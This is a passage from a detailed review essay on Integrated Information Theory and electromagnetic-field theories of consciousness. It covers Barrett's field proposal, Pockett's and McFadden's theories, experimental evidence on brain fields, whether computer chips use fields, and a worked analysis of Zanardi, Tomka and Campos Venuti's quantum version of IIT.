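According to the same summary, Tononi and Koch conceded both points but added that space-time may not be continuous at the fundamental level. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* also reports that IIT's creators accepted Barrett's critique but not his electromagnetic hypothesis. It questions whether physics at the Planck scale, around 10⁻³⁵ metres, is relevant to experience at all. Discrete space-time would help IIT in one respect, because a finite set of candidates always has a largest value. But a cubic millimetre would contain roughly 10⁹⁵ cells of that size, and nobody knows what their states or transition probabilities would be.

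In a 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues, including Anil Seth and Pedro Mediano, repeat the case for fields, noting that general relativity, Maxwell's electromagnetism and the standard model all use continuous fields in continuous time. They also see a practical benefit. Brain recordings are usually easier to model as continuous variables, so a field version of IIT might lead to better proxy measures even if nobody could compute the fundamental quantity. They remain agnostic about whether such a revision can succeed.

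There has been little progress on the mathematics. Kearney lists Barrett's paper among attempts to bring IIT closer to fundamental physics, but works mainly with Markov chains and Ising models, which are networks of two-state units. The measures for continuous signals don't supply the missing mathematics either, because they take a finite list of variables that a researcher has already chosen.

### Does intrinsic information have to be fundamental?

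Barrett's argument depends mostly on the third step, which is open to question. In the usual philosophical sense, a property is intrinsic to an object if it doesn't depend on anything outside the object. Many non-fundamental things have such properties. For example, whether a closed loop of rope has a knot in it doesn't depend on who looks at it.

Barrett could reply that information is different, because its amount depends on the level of description, as the photodiode shows. But if IIT's rule for selecting the level worked, the amount of information would not depend on the observer, even if the rule selected neurons. Barrett's third step therefore also needs the premise that no such rule can succeed. IIT's rule, which searches for the best grain, has serious problems, but problems with one rule don't prove that only fundamental entities can have intrinsic information.

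Even for a fundamental field, a uniform distribution depends on the choice of variable, as it does for a transistor's voltage and current. If an electric field has a maximum strength, a distribution uniform in strength puts half the probability below half the maximum, while one uniform in energy, which is proportional to the square of the strength, puts only a quarter there.

### The field at a single instant

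In 2026, Barrett and colleagues recommended changing IIT in two ways, by computing integrated information from fields and by computing it from the current state alone. Either change could be made without the other. In 2014, Barrett wrote that the structure "and/or dynamics" of the electromagnetic field must generate consciousness, which allows a formula that includes how the field changes.

The complete state of all the fields together fixes their future, but the electromagnetic field at one instant doesn't determine its own future, which also depends on how the charged matter moves. For example, an electron and a chloride ion at rest have practically the same electric field a short distance away, but the ion is about 65,000 times heavier, so the same push accelerates it far less. A formula that dropped the dynamics and used only the electromagnetic field at that instant would treat the two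 situations as nearly identical, although they respond very differently to intervention.

For IIT's developers, this would be a decisive objection. Someone less attached to cause-effect power could accept the objection and say that experience depends on the pattern that exists now, however it came about. This would be a field theory of consciousness inspired by IIT but with a different central claim. Including the matter fields, or the rate at which the electromagnetic field changes, would keep more of the original theory but bring back the difficulties with past and future states.

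### Is the classical field fundamental?

Barrett says that the quantum and classical descriptions of a field are equally fundamental as long as the field itself is fundamental. But physicists usually regard the classical electromagnetic field as an approximation to a quantum field, accurate when many photons act together. Barrett's objection to neurons is that they belong to a higher-level description, and it seems to apply to the classical field too.

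The approximation also fails at small scales. At body temperature, quantum effects become important for vibrations above about 6 trillion hertz, and many chemical bonds vibrate faster than that. A researcher interested only in brain rhythms could ignore these effects, but Barrett's formula is supposed to have no preferred grain. Applying it only down to some scale brings back the observer's choice of grain, while applying it at every scale includes a range where the classical field is the wrong description.

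Even the claim that the electromagnetic field isn't a combination of other fields needs qualifying, because in the standard theory of the electromagnetic and weak forces, physicists write it as a mixture of two fields that had a more equal status before the symmetry broke. Treating the mixture as the natural field to use in today's universe can be defended on the grounds that its particle, the photon, has no mass. That choice is reasonable, but it means that whether a field is "fundamental" depends on more than whether it is a combination of other fields.

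None of this rules out a field version of IIT, but it suggests that Barrett's argument calls for a quantum version, with the classical field as a useful approximation for brains.

### IIT's reply: cause-effect power comes first

Tononi and his colleagues disagree with the argument more fundamentally, because they don't think the list of entities in physics determines what exists. In *A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, Tononi and Boly (2025) start from experience, the one thing whose existence nobody can doubt. They define physical existence operationally, as cause-effect power, and reject what they call substrate ontologies, which hold that only elementary particles or fields with properties such as mass and charge exist. In their view, a complex, unfolded into its cause-effect structure, exists in its own right, while bodies, rocks and stars exist only for conscious observers,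 as collections of much smaller entities.

On this view, Barrett's second step lists useful constructs but doesn't show what has intrinsic existence. But an operational definition doesn't exclude fields. *What Does ‘Information’ Mean in Integrated Information Theory?* reads Tononi's cause-effect power as a criterion for existence, not a claim about metaphysical powers inside things. The electromagnetic field meets that criterion because it moves charges, and moving charges change it.

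Two further assumptions do exclude a continuous field. Tononi and Boly assume that the universe's substrate has a finite number of units, which they call finitism, and that it has smallest units updating in discrete steps, which they call atomism. They make these assumptions because, they say, the theory needs both to define its minima and maxima. That need isn't evidence that nature is built that way, and the axioms about experience don't imply it either. No experiment has reached a smallest step. Experimenters can only ever set and read a field with finite precision, which Tononi and Boly could cite in support, but better instruments keep improving that precision.

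Tononi and Boly also depart from ordinary physics with their "principle of becoming", which holds that the table of transition probabilities changes at each update, depending on which states occur. This applies readily to a brain, where activity strengthens or weakens synapses. Applied to the smallest units in the universe, it would mean that the basic rules change with events. Barrett's approach fits established physics better on this point, because in field theories the equations stay the same and a synapse changes because its matter moves.

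### Objections to the consciousness-first ontology

In *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism*, Cea, Negro and Signorelli (2023) argue that IIT 4.0's claim that only conscious experiences truly exist seems to conflict with its realism, the assumption that a world exists and persists independently of our own experience. If tables and planets exist only for observers, it is hard to see what that independent world contains.

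Cea and colleagues consider three replies to the contradiction. The first is that realism is only a guideline for research, but they answer that it still makes a claim about what exists. The second is that unconscious objects do exist, but only in a relative sense. This fails because realism requires them to exist independently of minds. The third is that such objects have a hidden nature that nobody can know, which conflicts with IIT's claim to know their nature. Cea and colleagues instead remove the contradiction by interpreting the external world as other experiences, though this may disappoint a reader who expected realism to include ordinary unconscious matter.

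The follow-up paper by Cea, Negro and Signorelli, *Only consciousness truly exists?* (2024), makes the problem more concrete with an example of three units, A, B and C. At first A and B together have a φs of 0.32, and A and C have 0.28, so AB is conscious and C is not part of any conscious system. When C is switched on and allowed to influence itself, the φs of AC rises to 0.30 and that of AB falls to 0.29. AB therefore loses its consciousness, although nobody has altered A, B or the connections between them. If C existed only in an observer's experience, changing it shouldn't be able to end another entity's existence.

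They also imagine an engineer wiring three logic gates together on a board to make a system with a φs of 0.42. Under IIT's ontology, the engineer seems to build something that truly exists from parts that do not truly exist.

IIT's proponents can answer that the parts are collections of tiny conscious entities, and therefore exist. Cea and colleagues reply that the smallest of these entities would have no parts, and IIT provides no way to measure the integration of something that can't be divided. This reply isn't conclusive, because published IIT calculations give single units a φs above zero when they influence themselves. Cea and colleagues also mention an alternative closer to Barrett's proposal, in which the smallest conscious entities are ripples in a fundamental field. A ripple extends through space, so it can at least be divided. If fields are fundamental, the engineer's problem also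 disappears, because the field in the components exists before anyone connects them.

### What one would have to measure in a chip

For a computer chip, Barrett's hypothesis would replace the wiring diagram with the electric and magnetic fields throughout the silicon, insulation and wires. Each field has three components, so every point needs six numbers. Sampling a layer one centimetre square and one micrometre deep at every nanometre would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ numbers per instant, and a formula that included dynamics would need many instants in each clock cycle. No instrument can record all this. Barrett admits that researchers can't record a brain's field in full detail either, but engineers know a chip's layout and could simulate much of its field from the voltages.

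The field description could distinguish machines that IIT's logic-gate analysis treats as identical. Two chips with the same logic diagram, running the same program, can have different fields if their transistors differ in shape, voltage or spacing. The field description would also remove some of the reasons IIT's proponents give for denying consciousness to computers. Tononi and Boly say that a typical large language model has a φs of zero because it is purely feed-forward, and that its units are only virtual. The fields in the hardware are physical, and they interact with matter in both directions.

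This doesn't mean that a chip is conscious on Barrett's hypothesis. The chip's field might be highly integrated, or it might consist of many small regions with little connecting them, as IIT's proponents conclude about the chip from its logic gates. Determining which is true would require a formula for the field's integrated information, which the hypothesis lacks.

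## Other electromagnetic field theories of consciousness and the evidence about brain fields

Several researchers had identified consciousness with a field in the brain before Barrett connected the idea to IIT. Their theories don't use Φ or any other measure of integrated information. Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness*, found 21 field theories and scored how specifically each answered seven questions, such as what minimum condition experience requires and where one experience ends and another begins. Sixteen described a specific mechanism for at least one question, but Barrett's didn't. None of the 21 had passed a direct experimental test.

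### Figure currents and Libet's mental field

In the 1920s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed that seeing a shape produces electric currents in the brain with the same structure as the shape. These "figure currents" would spread through the tissue instead of following nerve fibres, so putting metal or insulation in the visual cortex should distort both the currents and the perceived shape.

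In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes laid strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of one trained monkey and pushed gold pins into that of another. Both monkeys could still tell apart the patterns they had learned. In 1955 Roger Sperry and his colleagues ran more severe tests on cats. They embedded tantalum wires in the visual cortex, sliced it with many fine cuts, or inserted plates of mica, an insulator. The cats could still tell similar shapes apart nearly as well as before.

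The gold foil is weaker evidence than it looks because it may have disturbed slow currents very little. A metal surface in salty fluid quickly builds up a layer of charge that blocks steady current. Mica doesn't have this problem, and most neuroscientists took the experiments together as a refutation of Köhler.

Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist known for his work on the timing of decisions, revived the idea of a unifying field in the 1990s. *Neural Circuits, Microtubule Processing, Brain's Electromagnetic Field* describes his "cerebral mental field" as a hypothetical non-physical field that extends in space. Libet thought it unified experience and could influence neurons. He suggested a test, which nobody has done, in which a surgeon would cut every nerve connection to a slab of a patient's cortex but leave its blood supply intact. If stimulating the slab still produced an experience the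 patient could report, something other than nerve fibres must have carried it.

### Pockett's spatial patterns

In *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process* (2017), Susan Pockett of the University of Auckland identifies each sensory experience with a three-dimensional pattern of local field potentials, the voltage changes in the fluid around neurons. Electrodes can record these potentials. Neural processing produces these patterns, but she regards the processing itself as unconscious.

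Her argument starts from the anatomy of the cortex. Pyramidal cells have long parallel branches that reach up towards the brain's surface. When signals arrive near the tips, positive ions flow into the cell there and out near the cell body. This leaves the fluid outside the cell negative at the top and positive lower down. If many cells receive signals together, their effects add up to a large field. But signals from the sense organs mostly arrive first in layer 4, in the middle of the cortex, at star-shaped cells whose branches point in all directions, so their effects largely cancel.

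A large field therefore appears only when other areas send signals back to the sensory cortex, starting about 80 to 100 milliseconds after a stimulus. Magnetic pulses that disrupt the visual cortex at about this time can prevent a person from seeing the stimulus. Pockett infers that the field may be the experience. The timing would also fit a theory in which experience depends on the returning signals and the field is a by-product.

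*The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness* (Pockett, 2012) proposes that all conscious fields have a negative layer at the surface and two positive layers below it, separated by a neutral layer. The neutral layer corresponds to cortical layer 4, which motor areas lack, so activity in those areas should be unconscious. Pockett cites operations on awake patients in which stimulating the premotor cortex moved a limb while the patient denied having moved. Later recordings from the auditory cortex of awake monkeys fit the proposal less well. Pockett reported in 2017 that the negative region extended deeper than she had predicted and that the only positive region was in the bottom layers.

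In Pockett's theory, fields can influence the neurons that generate them, but they don't directly cause voluntary actions. A field's strength falls with the cube of distance, so its pattern disappears within a few millimetres, and the neurons that control movement are usually farther away. Pockett once considered this a potentially fatal objection to her theory. She now accepts that consciousness doesn't initiate actions, citing experiments in which people misjudge when, or even whether, they started a movement.

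Pockett's theory has no measure of integration. She lists binding, the process that combines features such as colour and shape, among the unconscious processes that researchers confuse with experience. But people can see and hear at the same time, and if the visual and auditory patterns each fade within millimetres, it is unclear what joins them into one experience.

Pockett says the work of Lashley and Sperry disproved the theory of figure currents, not her own. But wires and mica should also distort nearby local field potentials, so her theory implies some change in the animals' experience. If fields don't directly cause behaviour, the animals' choices would tell us little about that change.

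She has proposed a better test, in which an electrode would inject just enough current into the fluid around a patient's neurons to cancel the field that a click normally produces. If the synapses kept working but the patient no longer heard the click, she would conclude that the field had been the experience. By 2017 she had repeatedly failed to find anywhere to run the test. Even a positive result would leave some doubt, because cancelling the field would also remove its influence on the neurons, which could be why the patient no longer heard the click.

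### McFadden's cemi field

Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist at the University of Surrey, published his conscious electromagnetic information (cemi) field theory around the same time as Pockett's. In *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory*, he identifies consciousness with the part of the brain's field that is "downloaded to motor neurons" and can therefore communicate its content. McFadden (2023), in *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, says this causal role is a key difference between his theory and Pockett's. In his account, the field acts on voltage-sensitive channels in neurons' membranes, and we experience its influence on our movements as will.

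The theory relies on neurons firing in synchrony. McFadden estimates that the field of a single firing neuron reaches only about 200 others, but the fields of neurons that fire together add up. A strong field isn't enough for consciousness, however. He attributes the loss of consciousness during an epileptic seizure to fields that are strong and synchronised but too regular to carry much information about the world.

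McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, distinguishes integration in time from integration in space. An AND gate integrates information in time, because its output depends on what its two inputs were a moment earlier. By the time the output appears, the inputs may have changed, so no physical state contains all the information at once. McFadden thinks the same is true of neurons. A field integrates information in space, because its value at each point depends on all the charges around it. He illustrates this with an AND gate made from two transmitters and a receiver that could be anywhere in the field.

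This is a very different idea from integration in IIT, which measures what a system loses when a partition cuts it. It also overstates what the field does. Electromagnetic fields add under ordinary conditions, and in McFadden's example the receiver applies the AND rule. The field at any point consists of six numbers, and many arrangements of charges produce the same six. A neuron can respond to their sum without access to everything that contributed to it.

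McFadden also argues that we can have only one conscious thought at a time because the brain has only one field, in which thoughts interfere like ripples from two stones thrown into a pond. But such ripples pass through each other and continue much as before, and thousands of radio and television signals share a single electromagnetic field without merging. So if conscious tasks disrupt each other, the explanation probably involves the neurons that respond to the field.

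### Do the brain's fields influence neurons?

McFadden's theory requires the brain's fields to be strong enough to affect neurons' firing, and the evidence that they are has improved a great deal since he proposed it. In 2010 Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick studied slices of ferret visual cortex that produced slow rhythms like those of sleep. They applied oscillating fields of a few millivolts per millimetre, comparable to the fields in a living ferret's cortex, and the slices' rhythm synchronized with them. They then used each slice's activity to control the applied field. Feedback that imitated the natural field strengthened the rhythm, and reversed feedback weakened it.

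In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues used up to 12 electrodes to stimulate and record from individual pyramidal neurons in slices of rat cortex. The electric fields changed the voltage across a neuron's membrane by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron typically needs a change of 10 to 20 millivolts to fire. Even so, neurons that were already firing tended to synchronize their firing with the field, especially when it oscillated fewer than eight times a second.

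In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues found that slow waves could travel through slices of mouse hippocampus without synaptic transmission. When they cut a slice in two and placed the pieces back together, a wave could still cross the cut, but not when they separated the pieces by 0.4 millimetres. The most plausible explanation was that a field carried the wave across.

McFadden (2025), in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, cites a 2025 study of fruit flies in which a membrane channel adjusted how sensitive taste neurons were to each other's fields. The human version, HCN2, could substitute for the fly channel. McFadden proposes that HCN2 channels help neurons in the human brain respond to the cemi field. The fly study supports the idea that such channels can affect sensitivity to fields, but a fly's taste neurons share a tiny compartment inside a bristle,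 where fields have far more effect than they would across a human cortex.

One of McFadden's arguments about field strength is weaker. He estimates that thermal noise across a neuron's membrane is about 13 microvolts and points out that local field potentials range from 1 to 1,000 microvolts. But a local field potential is a voltage in the fluid around neurons, measured against a distant point. If it is the same all around a neuron, it shifts the inside and outside together and leaves the voltage across the membrane almost unchanged. The effect on the membrane depends on how much the potential differs along the length of the cell, which is why the slice experiments give fields in millivolts per millimetre.

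The evidence that fields influence neurons is therefore good, at least over short distances and for neurons close to firing, but it doesn't show that fields are conscious. A researcher who thinks neurons underlie experience can treat a field as one more way for neurons to affect their neighbours. IIT can do the same, because if changing one neuron's voltage alters another's chance of firing, the effect belongs in the table of transition probabilities whether it travels through a synapse or through the fluid between cells.

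Field theorists also cite correlations with perception. McFadden describes an experiment in which monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared from view. Field oscillations in early visual areas, particularly at 9 to 30 hertz, tracked what the monkeys saw, but the firing of neurons in the same areas didn't. He also cites research on working memory in which the neurons that encoded an item changed from trial to trial while the electric field stayed more stable. Both results are compatible with purely neural theories. Local field potentials mostly reflect the signals that neurons receive, so they can track perception when firing doesn't. A field also averages over many neurons, which makes it more stable than any one of them.

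### Barrett's two objections

In *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, Barrett writes that, on the theories of Libet, Pockett and McFadden, a person could still report an experience generated in a slab of cortex after a surgeon had cut the slab's outgoing connections, because the slab's field would reach the rest of the brain. He considers this incompatible with physics because cutting the connections would change the neural activity, which would change the field and therefore the experience.

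He is right that the field can't carry on unchanged without the activity that produces it. But physics doesn't prevent a field from crossing a cut, as the divided hippocampal slice shows. Distance is the bigger problem for Libet's slab. Pockett now says that conscious patterns fade within millimetres. McFadden relies on a similar limit to explain why patients can seem to have two separate streams of consciousness after surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, even though the brain's field has no gap. McFadden says that fields need relays of synchronised neurons to carry information over long distances, and that the surgery cuts those relays. This is reasonable, but it makes the unity of consciousness depend on wiring as well as on the field.

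Barrett's second objection is that none of the earlier theories connects a physical property of fields to a property of experience. He thinks integrated information could do this. The objection is somewhat unfair to McFadden, who had proposed in 2002 that awareness belongs to systems that integrate complex information in a field. McFadden has since developed the link between the field's extension in space and the unity of experience, though his argument has the weaknesses already described.

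Pockett suggests that the depth of the positive and negative layers distinguishes one sense from another, while variation along the cortex, on a scale of 1 to 3 millimetres, distinguishes experiences within a sense. This would help researchers predict experiences from fields, but it wouldn't explain why a particular pattern is a sound and not a colour. Pockett replies that nobody asks a physicist why an arrangement of atoms has the characteristics of matter. But physicists do answer such questions. For example, they can use the way carbon atoms bond to explain why diamond is hard and graphite is soft. Barrett wants a similar explanation for experience.

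### Field theories and computers

Pockett and McFadden both think artificial consciousness is possible, but not through software alone. Pockett predicts that hardware would be conscious if it produced the right spatial patterns. She suggests building the brain's anatomy in silicon or making several beams of radiation interfere. Beams that formed millimetre-sized patterns would need wavelengths of a few millimetres, so they would oscillate around 100 billion times a second, billions of times faster than the brain's fields. It is unclear from her theory whether that difference matters.

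McFadden argues that conventional computers are unconscious because engineers work to stop their components from communicating through fields. He thinks they lack general intelligence for the same reason, and says they can't, for example, interpret a line of poetry. Language models running on ordinary chips now interpret poetry readily, which counts against the link between fields and intelligence but doesn't show whether the chips are conscious.

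In 2025 McFadden outlined a hybrid computer with three layers. The first would contain ordinary logic and generate a field. The second would process information through interference, using components such as waveguides and antennas. The third would use field-sensitive transistors to feed the result back to the logic. He calls the design "very sketchy", and it includes no circuit or simulation.

McFadden's main precedent for computing with fields is an experiment at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. Researchers used artificial selection to configure a reprogrammable chip to distinguish two tones. After 5,000 generations the chip worked well, but it depended on some components that had no wired connection to its inputs or outputs. In 2020 McFadden wrote that the chip had coupled to the researchers' radio, while in 2025 he described coupling between the chip's own components. Unconnected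 components can also affect each other through heat or a shared power supply, so the result doesn't establish that the chip computed with fields.

### Do ordinary chips keep fields out of computation?

McFadden's claim about conventional hardware isn't true as he states it, because every transistor in a processor uses the electric field from its gate to switch. With 0.7 volts across 2 nanometres of insulation, that field is about 350 million volts per metre, or roughly 100 million times the strength that influenced neurons in the ferret slices. The transistor is quite similar in this respect to a voltage-sensitive channel in a neuron. Signals between transistors also travel as changes in the field around the wires, while the electrons drift far more slowly. McFadden himself says in *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (cemi) Field Theory* that all electrical phenomena are sensitive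 to the surrounding field.

Engineers try to suppress crosstalk, the unwanted influence of one wire on another. Suppose a neighbouring wire accounts for 30% of a wire's total capacitance. If nothing holds the wire's voltage steady, a 0.7-volt change on the neighbour shifts the wire's voltage by about 0.2 volts. In a working circuit, a logic gate limits the disturbance by holding the wire near its intended voltage. Designers also space wires apart, put grounded wires between them, and allow extra time for signals that crosstalk delays. Crosstalk can still cause errors in some memory chips, where repeatedly activating one row of cells can flip bits in the rows next to it, partly through electrical coupling between the lines.

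McFadden's claim is easier to defend if it is narrowed to say that designers prevent the combined field of many distant components from affecting a chip's output. His theory would then have to explain why a combined field can be conscious when the field inside a single transistor can't. Complexity might be part of the answer, since one transistor's field carries very little information. But the field across a whole processor is complex, and it includes the local fields that switch every transistor.

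Percy and colleagues encounter the same difficulty when they turn the cemi theory into a test for machines. They take 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre as the theory's threshold for a field to influence neurons, but point out that this number comes from brains. For other systems, they suggest checking whether a field affects any component that contributes to the output, a test that every working transistor passes. They also interpret the theory as giving minimal awareness to any system whose field encodes complex information, even if the field has no such influence. McFadden's own definition of consciousness is stricter, but he hasn't specified how complex a field must be or how far its influence must reach, so his theory doesn't yet clearly exclude an ordinary processor.

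## Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti's quantum version of the theory

Barrett's case for a field version of IIT suggests a quantum version. Zanardi, Tomka and Campos Venuti (2018), in *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory*, made the first direct translation of IIT's procedure into quantum mechanics. They started from version 3.0 and applied it to networks of small quantum systems such as qubits, not to fields. All three are physicists at the University of Southern California, and they say they aren't trying to explain consciousness. They wanted to know whether integration could help describe quantum information processing and classify phases of quantum matter.

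### What replaces the classical ingredients

| Classical IIT 3.0 | Quantum version |
|---|---|
| Unit with finitely many states | System with finitely many basis states, such as a qubit |
| Probability distribution | Density matrix |
| Table of transition probabilities | Completely positive, trace-preserving, unital map |
| Uniform noise | Maximally mixed state |
| Earth mover's distance | Trace distance |

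A completely positive, trace-preserving map is the most general update that quantum theory ordinarily allows for a density matrix. "Trace-preserving" means the probabilities still add up to 1. "Completely positive" means the result is a valid state even if the system was entangled with something outside it. Examples include the unitary evolution of an isolated system and a unitary evolution picked at random from several.

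A unital map must also leave the maximally mixed state unchanged. This restriction rules out resetting a qubit to |0⟩ or letting an excited atom settle into its lowest state. It also rules out the networks of AND gates that appear throughout the IIT literature, since an AND gate with random inputs outputs 0 three times in four. Zanardi and colleagues call the restriction a technical simplification, not a key requirement, but as it stands their formalism excludes some ordinary logic that classical IIT can handle.

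### Repertoires and the distance between them

To find the effect repertoire of a mechanism M over a purview P, one keeps M in its present state, puts everything else into the maximally mixed state, applies the map, and discards everything outside P:

ρ(P|M) = Tr_P′ U(Ψ_M ⊗ 1/d^|M′|).

Here U is the map, Ψ_M is the mechanism's state, and d is the number of basis states of each system. M′ and P′ are everything outside M and P, and Tr_P′ discards P′. The cause repertoire has the same form but uses the dual of U, which for unitary evolution is the same evolution run backwards.

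Zanardi and colleagues picture this physically as a medium that is infinitely hot everywhere except at M, where someone has cooled it to a definite state. The repertoire determines how well a measurement confined to P could detect that cooling one step later or earlier.

The trace distance D between two density matrices is half the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of their difference. It runs from 0 to 1. If someone receives one of the two states with equal probability, the best possible measurement identifies it correctly with probability (1 + D)/2. The trace distance doesn't depend on how far apart a unit's levels are, so it avoids one ambiguity that Barrett and Mediano found in the earth mover's distance, but it is one of several reasonable choices.

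The distance between a repertoire and the maximally mixed state is the mechanism's cause-effect information over that purview. A qubit in a pure (completely specified) state is 1/2 away from the maximally mixed state, and a pair of qubits in a pure joint state is 3/4 away.

Zanardi and colleagues depart from classical IIT by keeping the full joint density matrix instead of multiplying the separate units' probabilities, which would erase entanglement.

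### From mechanisms to Φ

To calculate φ, the integrated information of a single mechanism, one splits the mechanism and the purview into two parts each, lets each part of the mechanism act only on its own part of the purview, and combines the two resulting repertoires. For a given purview, φ is the smallest distance between the real repertoire and any such combination. The purview with the highest φ is the mechanism's core effect (or core cause), and the mechanism's own φ is the smaller of the values for its core cause and core effect. As in version 3.0, a mechanism with φ above zero contributes a "concept", roughly what version 4.0 calls a distinction.

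All the concepts then go into a single large matrix, the conceptual structure operator C(U). Each concept contributes two blocks on the diagonal, one with its core cause repertoire and one with its core effect repertoire, both multiplied by φ/2. Finally, one divides the network in two, replaces the influences between the halves with noise, and works out the operator again. Φ is the trace distance between the original operator and the closest one that any such cut produces:

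Φ(U) = min D(C(U), C(U_cut)).

The trace distance contains a factor of one half, so if a cut destroys some concepts and leaves the others unchanged, Φ is half the sum of the destroyed concepts' φ values.

Complexes work much as they do in IIT, except that everything outside the candidate becomes noise instead of staying fixed in its present state.

### Two qubits that exchange states

The swap that McQueen and colleagues later used is also the simplest worked example here. Both qubits start in the same pure state Ψ.

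When qubit 1 is the mechanism, qubit 2 starts out maximally mixed. After the swap, qubit 2 is in state Ψ and qubit 1 is maximally mixed. Qubit 1 therefore has no effect on its own future, and its effect on qubit 2 is at a distance of 1/2 from noise. With one qubit acting on one qubit, the only possible partition cuts the connection between them, so φ = 1/2. Qubit 2 has the same value by symmetry, and so do the causes, because the swap is its own inverse.

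The two qubits taken together as one mechanism add nothing. Their joint repertoire is Ψ for each qubit, the same as when 1 acts on 2 and 2 acts on 1 separately, so φ is zero. The network can be cut in only one way, which destroys both single-qubit concepts, so Φ is half of 1/2 + 1/2, or 1/2.

The classical copying pair has a Φ of 4 in version 4.0, but this isn't comparable to the quantum value, because the classical Φ is a sum of ibits and the quantum Φ is a distance between matrices. The two pairs do have the same structure, with one concept per unit, and each concept is about the other unit.

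### Doing nothing can score higher than interacting

Zanardi and colleagues also average the cause-effect information over all 16 combinations of mechanism and purview in a two-qubit network, counting the empty set as a mechanism or purview. For two independent qubits in pure states, with no operation applied, six combinations give 1/2, one gives 3/4 and the rest give zero, so the average is 15/64. The swap also gives 15/64. A controlled-NOT (CNOT) gate, where a control qubit determines whether a target qubit flips, gives only 11/64 in their calculation when both qubits start as |1⟩.

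The published average for the CNOT, 11/64, appears to be slightly too low. When the target is the mechanism and the control is noise, the outputs are (0,1) or (1,0) with equal probability. Each output is random on its own, but the two are correlated, and their joint state is at a distance of 1/2 from the maximally mixed state. Including this raises the average to 13/64. Multiplying the separate qubits' repertoires, the classical rule that the paper drops, gives 11/64. Both figures are lower than the score for doing nothing.

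This happens because a qubit that keeps its state constrains its own future perfectly. The average for n idle qubits is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ, which approaches its maximum as n grows and is about 0.93 for 20 qubits. But idle qubits in independent states have a Φ of zero, because cutting them apart changes nothing. Working through the definitions gives a Φ of 1/2 for the CNOT with the same starting state.

But Φ depends heavily on the starting state. If the control is still in |1⟩ but the target starts in |+⟩, the equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩, flipping the target changes nothing, so the CNOT has no effect and Φ drops to zero. Zanardi and colleagues state more generally that if a unitary map is diagonal in some basis of independent qubit states, and the network starts in one of those states, Φ is zero however strongly the map couples the qubits.

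### An entangled pair on which nothing acts

The opposite can happen with entanglement. Suppose two qubits are in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 and nothing acts on them. Each qubit alone is maximally mixed, so every combination of separate repertoires is also maximally mixed. The joint state is pure, so φ for the pair is 3/4, the maximum for two qubits. Zanardi and colleagues report that the network's Φ is also 3/4, and call this "entanglement activated integration".

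That Φ is hard to derive from their definitions. They cite an unpublished calculation for it, and the factor of one half that gave the swap a Φ of 1/2 would give this pair 3/8. A more basic difficulty is that the definition of Φ cuts the map, which does nothing here. Doing nothing to each qubit separately is the same as doing nothing to the pair, so cutting only the map gives a Φ of zero. Φ can be positive only if the cut also breaks the entanglement in the state.

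The φ of 3/4 is correct, but it is doubtful that it measures causation. Nothing an experimenter does to one entangled qubit changes the measurement statistics of the other. The same calculation also gives a positive value without entanglement. If two ordinary bits are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1, φ is 1/2. This case doesn't arise in classical IIT, where the calculation always starts from one definite state and such a mixture counts as an observer's ignorance. The entangled pair can't be dismissed in the same way, because its joint state is as definite as quantum theory allows.

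So anyone who wants to use this as a theory of consciousness has to decide whether a static correlation counts as cause-effect power. Classical IIT would give a φs of zero to two units that don't interact.

### Stopping a swap partway

The interaction that swaps two qubits takes time, and someone can switch it off early. The resulting partial swap is

U_t = cos t · (identity) + i sin t · (swap),

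where t runs from 0 (nothing happens) to π/2 (a full swap).

Each qubit's core effect changes with t. It is the qubit itself when sin² t is below 1/3, the pair when sin² t is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the other qubit when sin² t is above 2/3. Φ jumps at both thresholds because the procedure always selects a single core purview, and an arbitrarily small change in t can alter which one it selects.

The high Φ in the middle region is a quantum effect. At the halfway point each qubit has a φ of about 0.40. If the map instead either did nothing or performed a swap, each with probability 1/2, φ would be 0.25. The difference comes from a term in the density matrix that exists only when the two possibilities combine coherently.

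### How Φ grows with the number of qubits

Physicists often classify matter by how a quantity changes as a system gets larger, and Zanardi and colleagues do the same with Φ. They call a network's phase "holistic" if Φ grows exponentially with the number of qubits n, meaning that log₂ Φ divided by n approaches a value above zero as n increases. That value can be at most 1. If Φ grows only as a fixed power of n, the network counts as having low integration.

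They have one exact result for low integration. If the map only moves states around among n qubits, the network splits into cycles. With more than one cycle, Φ is zero and each cycle is a separate complex. With a single cycle of three or more qubits, the weakest cut isolates one qubit and destroys three concepts (that qubit's own, its predecessor's and its successor's). Φ is then half of 3 × 1/2, or 3/4, for any cycle length. Similarly, under the 2022 formula, a classical ring of perfect copiers has a φs of 2 ibits at any size.

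For the other networks they relied mainly on simulations of three to seven qubits. The table gives approximate values of Φ calculated from their fitted curves, and the exact value for the cycle.

| Network | Growth of Φ | Φ at 3 qubits | Φ at 7 qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction among all qubits at once | Roughly 2ⁿ | 1.7 | 30 |
| Two-body interactions around a ring | n to the power 2.38 | 1.5 | 12 |
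| Two-body interactions between all pairs | n to the power 2.03 | 1.6 | 9 |
| Single-cycle permutation | None | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At three qubits, the first three networks are hardly distinguishable. If the trends continued to 20 qubits, the ring would have a Φ of about 140 and the first network about 250,000.

### The all-qubit interaction

In the first network, the energy depends on whether the number of qubits in state |1⟩ is even or odd. Each qubit starts in |+⟩. If any group smaller than the whole network is considered alone at t = π/4, its qubits are equally likely to be all still in |+⟩ or all flipped to |−⟩, the superposition with the opposite sign. Describing parts of the group separately captures the flips within each part but not that all the qubits flip together, so every group of two or more qubits has a φ of at least 1/2.

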